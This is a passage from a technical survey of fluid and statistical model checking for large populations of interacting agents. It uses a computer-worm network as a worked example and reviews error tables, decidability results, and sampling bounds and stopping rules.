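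| Computers | Largest error | Largest error after correction | Error at the end of the period | Speed-up over simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0159 | 0.0088 | 0.0158 | 338 |
| 50 | 0.0121 | 0.0069 | 0.0120 | 380 |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 0.0020 | 478 |
| 200 | 0.0044 | – | 0.0018 | 508 |
| 500 | 0.0041 | – | 0.0008 | 585 |

The errors are small even for 20 computers, but the simulation used as the reference has its own error. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of an estimated probability is about 0.004 for a probability of 24%, and 0.005 for a probability of one half. The largest errors for 100 or more computers are no bigger than this, so they are consistent with a very accurate fluid calculation but too imprecise to determine how fast its error shrinks between 100 and 500 computers. For the same reason, the slightly larger error after correction at 100 computers is not evidence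 that the correction made the estimate worse.

At 20 and 50 computers, the errors are well above the sampling error, and the correction reduces them by about 40%. Some error remains because the correction still treats the tagged computer as independent of the population. In a network of 20 computers, for example, the infected fraction cannot exceed 95% while the tagged computer is susceptible.

The speed-ups depend on the number of simulation runs. With 100 runs instead of 10,000, the simulation would take about a hundredth of the time, so the fluid calculation would be only about three to six times faster. But the simulation's standard error would then be as high as 0.05, several times the largest fluid error in the table.

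For a network of 20 computers, these results suggest that the verdict is unreliable when the threshold is within about 0.02 of the calculated probability. This margin comes from one requirement in one model, and other models may need a wider margin.

### Timed automata

The requirement in the worm test depends on whether an infection came from inside or outside the network. An ordinary until formula cannot express this, because it refers only to states, and both kinds of infection lead to the same state. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore use a timed automaton, a small machine that changes state according to the agent's moves and a clock. The agent meets the requirement if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

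To calculate the probability, they combine the agent and the automaton into a larger agent. In the worm test, the automaton has three states (waiting, failed and succeeded) and the computer also has three, so the larger agent has nine. An infection from inside moves the automaton to the failed state before time 10 and to the succeeded state afterwards. They therefore use a separate rate matrix for each period and multiply the resulting probability matrices.

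Nested formulas are easier to handle in this logic than in CSL. When an inner formula's truth value changes, the automaton responds differently to later transitions, but no probability shifts between states at that instant. The outer formula's probability, plotted over time, can therefore have a kink but no jumps.

The clock in this version starts at time 0 and never resets. Bortolussi and Lanciani (2015), in *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties*, allow an agent's clock to reset after certain moves. In their example, an agent has to be reinfected within five time units of recovering, and every recovery restarts the clock. The current state is then not enough information, because the probability that a clock runs out at a given moment depends on how many agents reset theirs exactly five time units earlier. Delay differential equations can express this dependence because their right-hand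 sides include past values of the solution.

Bortolussi and Lanciani prove that the calculated probability converges to the true one. The average relative error over time, measured against simulation, was 9.3% for 250 agents, 2.0% for 500 and 1.2% for 1,000. At single moments, the relative error reached 78% even with 1,000 agents. The method was 23 times faster than simulation for 250 agents and 428 times faster for 1,000. It allows only one clock per agent, because resetting one of several clocks would leave the others running, and the model would have to track their values too.

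### Rewards

A reward is a quantity that an agent accumulates over time, such as energy used or hours out of service. Bortolussi and Hillston predicted that rewards over a bounded period would be relatively straightforward to add to fluid model checking, and Bortolussi and colleagues cite work that extends the method to rewards for single agents. A simple example is the expected time that a computer in the worm network spends infected. If all computers start susceptible, this is the area under the curve i(t), which is about 5.6 time units over the first 10 time units.

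### Checking on the fly in discrete time

*On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (Latella, Loreti and Massink, 2013) presents a version for agents that all update at the same moments. This version explores states only as needed and checks formulas in PCTL, a logic similar to CSL in which deadlines are counted in steps.

To find the probability of reaching a goal within k steps, the algorithm returns 1 if the current state is a goal state, and 0 if the state is unsafe or no steps are left. Otherwise it calls itself for every possible next state with k − 1 steps left, and averages the results, weighted by the transition probabilities.

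The same algorithm can check either the exact model or its fluid approximation. In the exact model, each global state lists every agent's state, so the number of possible next states can be enormous. In the fluid approximation, a global state consists of the tagged agent's state and the occupancy vector. The recurrence for the fluid limit determines the next occupancy vector, so there are never more possible next global states than the agent has states. Nested formulas need no special treatment, because the algorithm always tracks the current occupancy vector.

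A formula can also combine a condition on the agent with one on the population. One example from Latella and colleagues requires the worm to be active on fewer than 25% of the computers until the tagged computer catches it. They checked this formula on the exact model with eight computers, which took 3.4 seconds with their algorithm and 52 seconds with PRISM. For two other formulas, their algorithm was about 2.5 and 3.7 times faster than PRISM. They prove that the fluid version is correct in the limit of large N.

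They implemented the method in a prototype called FlyFast. For continuous time, Bortolussi and Hillston left a working implementation to future work. Bortolussi and colleagues mention two programs, iNA and the Matlab toolbox CERENA, that can calculate higher-order corrections to the population averages. A time-bounded until formula without nesting needs no special software, because any numerical solver for differential equations can handle it. The formula in the worm example adds two equations to the three of the fluid limit.

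## Properties of the population as a whole

A network operator usually cares less about one particular computer than about how many are affected at once. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the single-agent method to such questions. One is the example from the first section, which requires that, with probability at least 0.8, at most a third of the computers are infected twice from inside the network within four time units, with the first infection between times 1 and 2. The fluid limit predicts the fraction of computers infected in this way, but the probability that this fraction is at most a third depends on how much it varies between runs.

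### Why a probability needs the fluctuations

The fluid limit gives a single value for the fraction of computers with a given history, so the fluid estimate of the probability is 1 if this value is below a third and 0 if it is above. With the constants used so far, a patched computer stays immune for 100 time units on average, so fewer than one computer in a thousand is infected twice in this way and the requirement holds easily.

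The fluid answer is less useful when the threshold is close to the predicted fraction. Suppose that, long after the outbreak, at most 11% of the computers may be infected at a given moment, again with probability at least 0.8. The fluid limit settles at 10.6%, so its answer is yes for every network size. The linear noise approximation adds a variance of 0.112/N and gives these results:

| Computers | Average number infected | Standard deviation | Probability that at most 11% are infected |
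|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 106 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 1,061 | 33 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 10,608 | 106 | 99.99% |

By this estimate, a network of 1,000 computers fails the requirement, while networks of about 5,000 or more meet it. If the threshold were 10%, the fluid estimate of the probability would be 0, but a network of 1,000 computers would have a 30% chance of meeting the threshold.

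Checking a single agent does not give the missing variance either. If the N computers were independent, each with a 10.6% chance of being infected, the variance of the infected fraction would be 0.095/N. The actual variance is 18% larger, however large the network is. This is compatible with decoupling, which makes any fixed number of computers independent in the limit, because the covariance between two computers is only about 0.017/N. But the network has about N² ordered pairs of computers, which together add about 0.017/N to the variance of the fraction.

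### Counting the agents that meet a requirement

The infected computers in the table can be counted from their current state. To count computers by their history, Bortolussi and colleagues combine each agent with a timed automaton, as in the single-agent method. For the double infection, the automaton needs four states: no infection yet, one infection, two infections, and discarded because the first infection came too early. Each computer has three states of its own, so the new population model has 12 counts, whatever the size of the network.

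Each kind of event then splits into several versions. An infection inside the network involves a susceptible computer whose automaton is in some state q and an infected computer whose automaton is in some state q′. The rate of this version is

κ_inf · X_{S,q} · X_{I,q′} / N,

where X_{S,q} is the number of susceptible computers with automaton state q. Adding the rates of all versions gives the original infection rate, so the automata observe the outbreak without changing it.

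The program splits time at the clock constants, here 1, 2 and 4, as it does for a single agent. It solves the fluid and covariance equations for one period and uses the final values to start the next.

An additional variable, X_final, goes up by one whenever a computer first enters an accepting state. The computer then always remains in some accepting state, so at the deadline X_final is the number of computers that meet the requirement. Bortolussi and colleagues introduce X_final because adding up the variances of the counts in the separate accepting states would overestimate the variance of their total. A computer that has already succeeded can still be patched or reinfected, which changes the separate counts but not the total. Including the covariances between these counts would also correct the overestimate.

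The last step is to treat X_final as Gaussian and integrate its density over the allowed range. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that the error in the resulting probability goes to zero as N grows, even when the fluid value lies exactly on the threshold, where the fluid limit does not determine the probability. In that case, the probability of staying at or below the threshold tends to one half, provided the fluctuations do not vanish.

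In small populations, it matters that a count is a whole number. A network of 100 computers meets the 11% requirement if at most 11 are infected, and the best Gaussian estimate integrates up to 11.5. The table above includes this correction. Without it, the first probability would be 55% instead of 61%.

A requirement can also concern the number of computers that satisfy a CSL formula at a given time. The program first finds the states in which the formula is true for a single agent, then adds the counts for those states. The previous section called a computer calm if it is susceptible and its risk of infection within 1.7 time units is below 50%. No computer is calm at time 5. In the long run all susceptible computers are calm, which is about 41 in a network of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 6.6. The probability that at least 30 are calm is therefore about 96%.

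### Errors by population size

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the method on two histories in the worm network: an infected computer is patched before it infects another, and a computer's first infection from inside the network comes after a given time. For each network size, they drew 20 random combinations of rates and thresholds and compared the calculated probability with results from 5,000 simulated runs at 1,000 points in time. The table gives the largest error over time, both for the worst combination and averaged over all 20.

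| Computers | Patched before infecting: worst | Patched before infecting: average | Late infection: worst | Late infection: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.134 | 0.042 | 0.248 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 0.087 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.138 | 0.062 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.137 | 0.054 |
| 500 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.119 | 0.040 |

They call the errors for late infection reasonably small, but an error of 0.12 with 500 computers could easily reverse a verdict at a threshold of 0.8. Sampling error does not explain an error that large, since the standard error of 5,000 runs is at most 0.007. Sampling error could account for much of the average error of 0.012 in the other test.

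These errors are much larger than those for single agents, partly because a distribution is harder to approximate than an average. The bias of a count stays roughly constant as N grows, while its standard deviation grows like √N. Shifting the count by one computer therefore changes a probability by order 1/√N, compared with the 1/N error typical of single-agent probabilities. Bortolussi and colleagues also looked for predictors of the error's size, and the error in the average of X_final was one of the two most informative.

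The calculation took 0.06 seconds for one history and 0.3 seconds for the other, regardless of N. Simulating 10,000 runs took between 22 and 43 seconds.

### Moment closure and maximum entropy

Moment closure can improve estimates of the average and variance for small populations. In the worm model, the exact equation for the average E[s·i] contains the third-order moments E[s²·i] and E[s·i²], and their equations contain fourth-order moments. This continues indefinitely, so the method has to make an assumption that limits the system to a finite number of equations.

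Bortolussi and colleagues use low-dispersion closure, which sets all central moments from some order upwards to zero. Central moments are averages of products of deviations from the mean. If those of order three are zero, then

E[s²·i] = E[i]·E[s²] + 2·E[s]·E[s·i] − 2·E[s]²·E[i],

and the equations for the means and second moments form a closed system. Cutting the chain at a higher order usually gives better estimates, though not always. It also takes more equations: nine counts have 54 moments up to order two and 714 up to order four. High-order equations are often stiff, which makes them difficult to solve numerically.

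The moments then have to be turned into a probability. Many distributions share the same first few moments, and the maximum-entropy method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which adds as little further information as possible. This distribution has the density

p(x) = (1/Z) · exp(−λ₁x − λ₂x² − … − λ_m x^m),

where Z makes the total probability 1 and an optimisation program chooses the λ's to match the m known moments. With two moments the result is a Gaussian. With four it can have two peaks, which could suit a population that ends in one of two very different outcomes. Bortolussi and colleagues expected higher-order methods to help most in such systems but left the tests to future work.

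The evidence for this combination is thin. It was tested on whole-population requirements only for 20 computers, and the results are given as curves instead of a table of errors. With one set of rates, it was slightly better than the linear noise approximation. With another, the linear noise approximation was inaccurate, and the optimisation ran into numerical problems, so moment closure was left out of the comparison. A different correction, the system size expansion, worked considerably better with those rates. It adds terms that shrink as N grows, so its estimates still converge to the correct probability, whereas the behaviour of other closures in large populations is less clear.

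### Formulas about the occupancy vector

If the population is so large that fluctuations do not matter, a formula can refer directly to the occupancy vector. In 2013, Kolesnichenko, Remke, de Boer and Haverkort published a logic for mean-field models, which Bortolussi and colleagues describe as a simpler approach based on expected values. A formula in this kind of logic might require that fewer than 20% of all computers are susceptible now and will be infected within the next 1.7 time units.

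A program can check this by multiplying the fraction of computers in each state by the probability that a computer in that state has the required future. At time 0, all computers are susceptible and each has a 32% risk, so the fraction is 32% and the formula is false. At time 4, the risk for a susceptible computer is 76%, but only 14.9% of the network is still susceptible, so the fraction is about 11% and the formula is true. Latella and colleagues note that their discrete-time logic can be extended with similar conditions on the whole system.

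### When a fraction first crosses a threshold

An operator may also want to know how soon an outbreak will reach half of the network. Suppose the fluid limit reaches the threshold at time τ while rising at speed v. A run that is slightly above the curve by an amount δ then crosses about δ/v earlier. The crossing time is therefore approximately Gaussian, with mean τ and variance

C(τ) / (N·v²),

where C(τ)/N is the linear noise variance of the fraction at time τ.

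For example, consider a worm with no patching, where 10% of the computers are infected at the start and each infected computer contacts others at rate 1. The infected fraction follows dx/dt = x(1 − x) and reaches one half at time 2.20, when it is growing at a rate of 0.25. With 1,000 computers, the fraction has a standard deviation of about 0.029 at that time, so the time at which it reaches one half has a standard deviation of about 0.029/0.25 ≈ 0.12. The probability that half of the network is infected by time 2.3 is about 81%. The time to reach one half is also a sum of 400 independent waiting times, and adding their variances gives almost the same standard deviation.

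This formula fails if the curve never reaches the threshold or only touches it. The population then crosses only if a fluctuation carries it over at some moment in the period, and the distribution at each separate moment is not enough to determine how likely this is. Bortolussi and colleagues cite two approaches to such problems. In 2014, Bortolussi and Lanciani used central limit results for crossing times, and in 2016, Bortolussi, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Laurenti replaced the Gaussian process with a discretised version.

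Without a deadline, the fluid limit and a finite population can give opposite answers. If the worm model starts at its resting point, the infected fraction in the fluid limit stays at 10.6% forever. In a finite network, every combination of counts can occur, so there will eventually be a moment when every computer is infected. Questions about unlimited time therefore have to be read as questions about the limiting equation.

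### Unlimited time without interaction

The simplest limiting equations describe agents that do not interact. Each agent then follows the same Markov chain, and the average fraction of agents in each state equals one agent's probability of being in that state, for any population size N. If all agents move in synchronized steps, multiplying the vector of starting fractions by the chain's transition matrix n times gives the fractions after n steps. It is unknown whether any algorithm can always determine if one of these fractions ever crosses a given threshold.

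The difficulty comes from linear recurrence sequences, in which each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous k terms. The number k is called the order, so the Fibonacci sequence has order 2. The Skolem problem is to decide whether such a sequence contains a zero, and the Positivity problem is to decide whether all its terms are at least zero. Mathematicians have worked on the Skolem problem for almost 90 years, but it is still open, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026). The same paper notes that an algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem.

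Akshay, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Reachability problems for Markov chains*, ask whether the probability of getting from one state to another in n steps ever equals a given number. They show that an algorithm for this question would also solve the Skolem problem. Vahanwala (2023), in *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains*, gives a construction that uses only ergodic chains, whose distribution converges to the same stationary distribution from every start. From a sequence u of order k, it builds a chain with k + 1 states in which, for suitable starting and target states,

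probability of being in the target state after n steps = 1/(k+1) + η·u_n/ρⁿ.

Because the constants η and ρ are positive, the probability equals 1/(k+1) exactly when u_n is zero, and is less than 1/(k+1) exactly when u_n is negative. An earlier construction needed 4k + 5 states and produced chains that were not ergodic. *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (2024) contains a similar result for reaching a set of distributions, even if the set is at most two-dimensional.

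Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, give a concrete sequence of order 6 that nobody can resolve:

u_n = 2(−4+7i)ⁿ + 2(−4−7i)ⁿ + 4(8+i)ⁿ + 4(8−i)ⁿ + n,

where i is the square root of −1. It begins 12, 49, 374, 6003. They show that it has at most one zero, which would have to come after term 10^1000. Vahanwala's construction turns this sequence into an agent with seven states. Nobody knows whether the expected fraction of such agents in a certain state is ever exactly one seventh.

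This open case has little practical importance. The fraction converges to one seventh exponentially fast, so after 10^1000 steps it would differ from one seventh by far less than one agent's share of any real population. For ergodic chains, the difficulty arises only when the threshold equals the fraction's long-run value. Otherwise, a program can calculate a time after which the fraction stays on one side of the threshold, then check the finitely many earlier steps.

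Agents with few states can also be handled when the threshold equals the long-run value. Bacik and colleagues report that the Skolem problem is decidable up to order 4 and Positivity up to order 5. Subtracting the long-run value from the fraction leaves a sequence of order at most one less than the number of states, so a program can decide whether the fraction ever equals this value for ergodic agents with up to five states, and whether it ever falls below this value for those with up to six. They also report that versions of these problems that allow small perturbations are typically easier, and that some are decidable.

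In continuous time, the sequence becomes a combination of exponential functions. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) cites algorithms for some of the corresponding reachability problems. The correctness of these algorithms depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials.

### Unlimited time with interaction

Interaction makes the equations nonlinear, and reachability for polynomial differential equations is proven to be undecidable in general, not just an open problem. These equations can simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A solution can be made to enter a certain region exactly when the simulated program stops, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program stops.

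Stability can also be undecidable. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for all equations whose right-hand sides contain only terms of the same degree, whether the origin is stable and attracts every solution. The fixed-point method for long-run behaviour needs a condition of this kind. These theorems cover broad classes of equations, so they do not by themselves settle the question for population models, whose fractions stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

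Taking the limit therefore replaces an infinite family of populations, for which verification is undecidable in general, with a single system of a few equations that does not depend on N. Questions about the system's behaviour over unlimited time can still be undecidable.

### Invariants over distributions

An undecidability result leaves open the possibility of proving individual cases. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, look for an inductive distributional invariant, a set of distributions with three properties:

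- It contains the starting distribution.
- If it contains a distribution, it also contains the distribution one step later.
- Every distribution in it meets the requirement.

By induction, the requirement then holds at every step.

Their running example can describe machines that need maintenance. At each step, half of the working machines start maintenance, which takes two steps. With c for the fraction working, a for the fraction in their first step of maintenance and b for the fraction in their second, the next fractions are

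a′ = c/2, b′ = a, c′ = b + c/2.

All three fractions start at one third, and at least a quarter of the machines must always be working. The condition c ≥ 1/4 is not inductive on its own. If a = 3/4, b = 0 and c = 1/4, for example, only an eighth of the machines work at the next step. Adding the condition a ≤ c solves the problem, because

c′ − a′ = b

c′ − 1/4 = (3/4)·b + (1/4)·(c − a).

Both right-hand sides are at least zero whenever a ≤ c, so both conditions hold again at the next step. The requirement therefore holds at every step for every starting distribution that satisfies the two conditions.

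The proof concerns expected fractions. In the long run, the number of machines working at a given step, out of 20 independent machines, is distributed like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. At about 0.6% of steps, fewer than five machines are working, so a real group of 20 will eventually violate the requirement.

Akshay and colleagues automate the search for linear conditions of this kind. Their program starts with a template, a fixed number of linear inequalities with unknown coefficients. By Farkas' lemma, one set of linear inequalities implies another only if each inequality in the second set is a combination of those in the first with non-negative weights, as in the two equations above. The search then becomes a matter of solving a system of polynomial constraints on the coefficients and weights, which a program can do with memory polynomial in the size of the problem.

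They also allow choices, such as when to send a machine to maintenance, and the program finds a suitable strategy together with the invariant. If the strategy depends only on the current state of each agent, the method is relatively complete, meaning that it finds a strategy and an invariant of the chosen form whenever they exist. A second version allows more general strategies but can miss solutions. This generality is sometimes necessary because even simple examples can require randomised strategies with unlimited memory.

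Determining whether any safe starting distribution exists is easier. Akshay and colleagues cite an algorithm for requirements that define a closed convex polytope. The algorithm looks for a safe distribution that some strategy can keep unchanged. In the machine example, the distribution with a = b = 1/4 and c = 1/2 meets the requirement and stays the same at every step.

The same idea works for nonlinear equations. In the fluid limit of the worm model, the infected fraction never rises above 93% if it starts below that level. When 93% of the computers are infected, at most 7% are susceptible, so the infection rate per computer in the network is at most 0.07 × (0.1 + 0.93) = 0.072. Patching removes infections at rate 0.08 × 0.93 = 0.074, so the infected fraction falls. The bound is loose, since the actual peak in the earlier example is 75.6%, but it holds for all time and takes only two multiplications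 to check.

Some true statements cannot be proved with a semialgebraic invariant, which is an invariant defined by polynomial inequalities. Bacik and colleagues report an algorithm that decides whether a linear recurrence sequence has one. For the order-6 sequence above, the algorithm shows that no such invariant can prove the absence of a zero. They also give a sequence of order 10 whose terms are non-negative at least up to n = 1,000,000 and for all sufficiently large n. Nobody knows whether any term in between is negative, and no semialgebraic invariant can rule it out.

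## Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking simulates a model many times from the same initial state, checks a property on each run, and estimates the property's probability from the share of runs that satisfy it. It does not list the model's states. Because it simulates the finite population, the estimate has no error from taking an infinite-population limit, but the sampled runs may be unrepresentative.

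Suppose a verifier wants the probability that a particular computer in a network of 1,000 catches the worm within 1.7 time units. Each simulation run starts with every computer susceptible and draws random waiting times and events until that computer is infected or patched, or time 1.7 passes. If the computer is infected in 3,200 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability is 32%.

PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends sampling for very large models because the simulator works directly from the model's description. Hérault et al. (2004) used sampling to check a system of 500 "dining philosophers", a standard puzzle in which neighbouring processes compete for shared resources.

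### How many runs an estimate needs

Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share of n independent runs that satisfy the property. By the Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that p̂ misses p by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). To keep this below δ, the verifier needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| Error ε | Runs for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) | Runs for 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) |
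|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

The number of runs that statistical model checking needs does not depend on the number of agents or states. Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many.

The Okamoto bound requires more runs than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) instead recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this interval needs at most 9,701 runs.

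Each run of the worm model simulates 1,000 computers that all start susceptible, so the program could average over all of them instead of looking at only one. Computers in the same run share one outbreak, however, so they are not independent samples. By the linear noise approximation, one run provides as much information as somewhat under 300 independent computers. Even with this averaging, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs, because it allows for the largest possible variation between them. The empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the variance seen in the sample, requires about 1,300.

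A sample can also be used to estimate the distribution of a quantity, such as the peak number of infected computers. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at every threshold at once, with the same formula for n. A verifier can therefore use 18,445 runs to estimate the probability that the peak stays below 700, 750 or any other number, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are within 0.01 of the true values.

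Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, applied this inequality to a model with 17 billion states. From 1,000 runs, they placed the 0.3-quantile of a reward (the smallest value that the reward stays at or below with probability at least 0.3) between 10 and 11. They obtained a lower bound of 11.82 for the mean but no upper bound, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to raise the mean.

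### What the confidence means

A 95% confidence level means that if the verifier repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability. The verifier can't tell from the output whether a particular interval, such as 31% to 33%, contains it.

A verifier who checks 100 requirements at 95% confidence may get about five wrong intervals. Reducing the error probability of each interval to 0.0005 gives 95% confidence that all 100 are right. This raises the number of runs from 18,445 to 41,471, and the same runs can be used for all 100 requirements.

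Statistical model checking has a probability of error that a proof does not have. An exact parameterized proof also covers every population size, whereas a statistical estimate for 1,000 computers guarantees nothing about 2,000 computers, or about 1,000 with a different patching rate.

The difference is largest for requirements that allow no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so n runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. After 18,445 such runs, a failure rate of one in 6,200 is still possible. No number of runs can lower the bound to zero, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

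### Testing a threshold

Often a verifier only needs to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) proposed using Wald's sequential probability ratio test for CSL formulas. After each run, the test checks whether the evidence is sufficient to stop, so it usually needs fewer runs when the probability is far from the threshold.

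The formula `P<0.2 [ susceptible U<1.7 infected ]` shows how it works. No test can reliably separate 0.2 from 0.1999999, so the verifier chooses an indifference region, here from 0.19 to 0.21, in which either verdict is acceptable. The program then tracks the ratio

R = probability of the results so far if p = 0.21 / probability of the results so far if p = 0.19.

R starts at 1. A run in which the computer is infected multiplies it by 0.21/0.19, or about 1.105, and any other run multiplies it by 0.79/0.81, or about 0.975. The test rejects the formula when R reaches 99 and accepts it when R falls to 1/99. These limits are chosen so that, to a close approximation, the test wrongly rejects the formula at most 1% of the time if p is 0.19 or less, and wrongly accepts it at most 1% of the time if p is 0.21 or more.

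With 1,000 computers, the true value of p is about 0.32, and the test needs about 300 runs on average to declare the formula false. Estimating p to within 0.01 at 99% confidence would take 26,492 runs by the Okamoto bound. The test's advantage shrinks as p nears the threshold of 0.2, where the test would take about 8,400 runs on average and be about equally likely to return either verdict.

Both procedures require new independent runs on demand. *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* gives an algorithm for cases where a verifier has only recorded runs, such as logs. The verifier can still draw conclusions but cannot fully control the probability of a wrong answer.

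### Stopping rules that break the guarantee

Wald's test may stop early because its limits on R allow for a check after every run, which ordinary confidence intervals do not. A common shortcut, the Chow–Robbins method, computes an interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. The textbook interval for a proportion has a width proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is zero if no run has succeeded yet. If the true probability is 10% and the program first checks after ten runs, there is a 35% chance that none of them has succeeded, in which case the program stops and reports a probability of zero.

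Real tools have safeguards against such extreme cases, but the program is still more likely to stop when the sample happens to look favourable. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that let users specify the error in a probability and found that only two, Plasma Lab and SBIP, used a method with a proven guarantee by default. In tests on 44 expected rewards, intervals from the Chow–Robbins method at a nominal 95% confidence contained the true value 93.7% of the time on average, but only 72.3% in the worst case. Because the average is close to 95%, a user could easily miss the problem.

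A simple remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Budde and colleagues added this to their tool, MODES, using the worst case of the Clopper–Pearson interval. A two-step version allots part of the error probability to a rough estimate of p, then uses that estimate to calculate how many more runs are needed.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that intervals with a correct guarantee for each fixed n lose it under repeated checking. For the usual kinds of interval, there are probabilities p and confidence levels at which a program that checks forever is certain to produce, at some point, an interval that does not contain p. The paper replaces these intervals with confidence sequences, whose guarantee holds for all n simultaneously.

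One way to build a confidence sequence uses imaginary bets. For every candidate value q, a gambler starts with one coin and bets on the result of each run, at odds that are fair if q is the true probability. If q is correct, no strategy gives the gambler more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The program therefore discards every q against which the gambler has reached 20 coins, and the remaining values form an interval with 95% confidence. The verifier can check this interval after every run and stop at any time, but it shrinks slightly more slowly than an interval for a fixed number of runs.

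Kueffner and colleagues combined confidence sequences with a new way to interleave sampling and calculation. Their method is sound and, in their benchmarks, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best implementation. The benchmarks use models with choices, whose transition probabilities the program has to learn, so this factor does not carry over to simple simulation of a known population.

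### Rare events

An error of 0.01 is useless when estimating a probability of one in a million. For such rare events, the relative error matters, and reducing its standard deviation to 10% takes about 100/p runs, where p is the event's probability. In the epidemic without immunity described earlier, with 100 agents, the risk of extinction within 1,000 time units is about 8 in a million, so estimating it this precisely takes over 12 million runs of 1,000 time units each.

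Importance sampling changes the model so that the event happens more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose a system fails only after six faults in a row, each with probability 0.1, so the failure probability is one in a million. If the simulator raises the probability of each fault to 0.5, one run in 64 fails on average. Each failing run gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 and every other run gets zero, so the expected average weight is still one in a million. With 10,000 runs, the relative standard error is about 8%. Plain simulation would need about 160 million runs for the same accuracy.

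Splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and spends more of the simulation on runs that get close to the event. The program saves the state of any run that reaches an intermediate level, such as the first fault, and starts many new runs from there. In the same example, it could make 10,000 attempts at each of the six stages and multiply the six success rates. The resulting estimate would have a relative standard error of about 7% and take 60,000 short simulations.

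Both methods depend on knowing how the event comes about. If a population can fail in two ways and the altered model makes only one of them more likely, the sample may miss the other entirely and the estimate may still appear precise. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a single outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 accounts for the whole expected reward. With 500 runs, the chance of never seeing that outcome is about 61%, and a standard interval with nominal 95% coverage contained the true value only about 39% of the time. Sound bounds for ordinary probabilities rely on every result lying between 0 and 1, but the weights in importance sampling can be much larger than 1.

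### Unlimited time, nested formulas and choices

A simulation has to stop at some point, so Younes and Simmons allow only formulas with a time limit. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha extended the method to until formulas with no time limit in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, by Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, describes a way to monitor each run for signs that it has entered a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that the chain can never leave and in which it keeps returning to every state. Once a run has entered such a set, its long-run behaviour is settled and the run can end.

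A verifier also needs to know which transitions are possible, or a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate why with a coin that has so far shown only tails. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. Even with this knowledge, verifying a large population may take too long to be practical. With 100 agents, the epidemic above lasts so long that it would seem never to end in ordinary runs.

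Nested formulas require many more simulations, because deciding whether an outer run satisfies its formula may mean testing the inner formula in many states along that run, with new simulations each time. If the outer test needs 300 runs and each involves 50 inner tests of 300 runs, the total is 4.5 million inner runs. Errors in the inner tests also make the outer test less reliable. Younes and Simmons bound this effect and adjust Wald's test accordingly. In the earlier example, inner errors of 1% narrow the usable gap from 0.19–0.21 to 0.1981–0.2079. At about 2% the gap closes, and the adjusted test can no longer separate the two cases.

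Some models also contain choices without probabilities, such as which computers an operator patches first. A simulator that picks at random gives the result for one strategy, while a safety requirement usually concerns the worst strategy. The methods of Kueffner and colleagues cover all strategies by estimating the transition probabilities of every relevant action in every relevant state. But they have to store these estimates, so the number of states is again a limit, and they cannot handle a population with 10²¹ states unless few of them are relevant.

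### Agent-based models and language-model agents

Many simulators of large populations are ordinary programs without a formal model. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) analyses such simulators with MultiVeStA, a tool that treats the simulation as a black box and only needs to reset it with a new random seed, advance it by one step, and read the value of a quantity. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) uses the same tool to study how a macroeconomic model responds to changes in its settings.

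In *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) applied MultiVeStA to a model of 20 agents who either work with known technologies or search for new ones. The tool added runs in blocks of 30 until the 95% confidence interval for the logarithm of total output was at most 1 wide. Some settings needed only 30 or 60 runs. In others, where agents carried more of their skills over to new technologies, output varied so much between runs that the intervals never became narrow enough.

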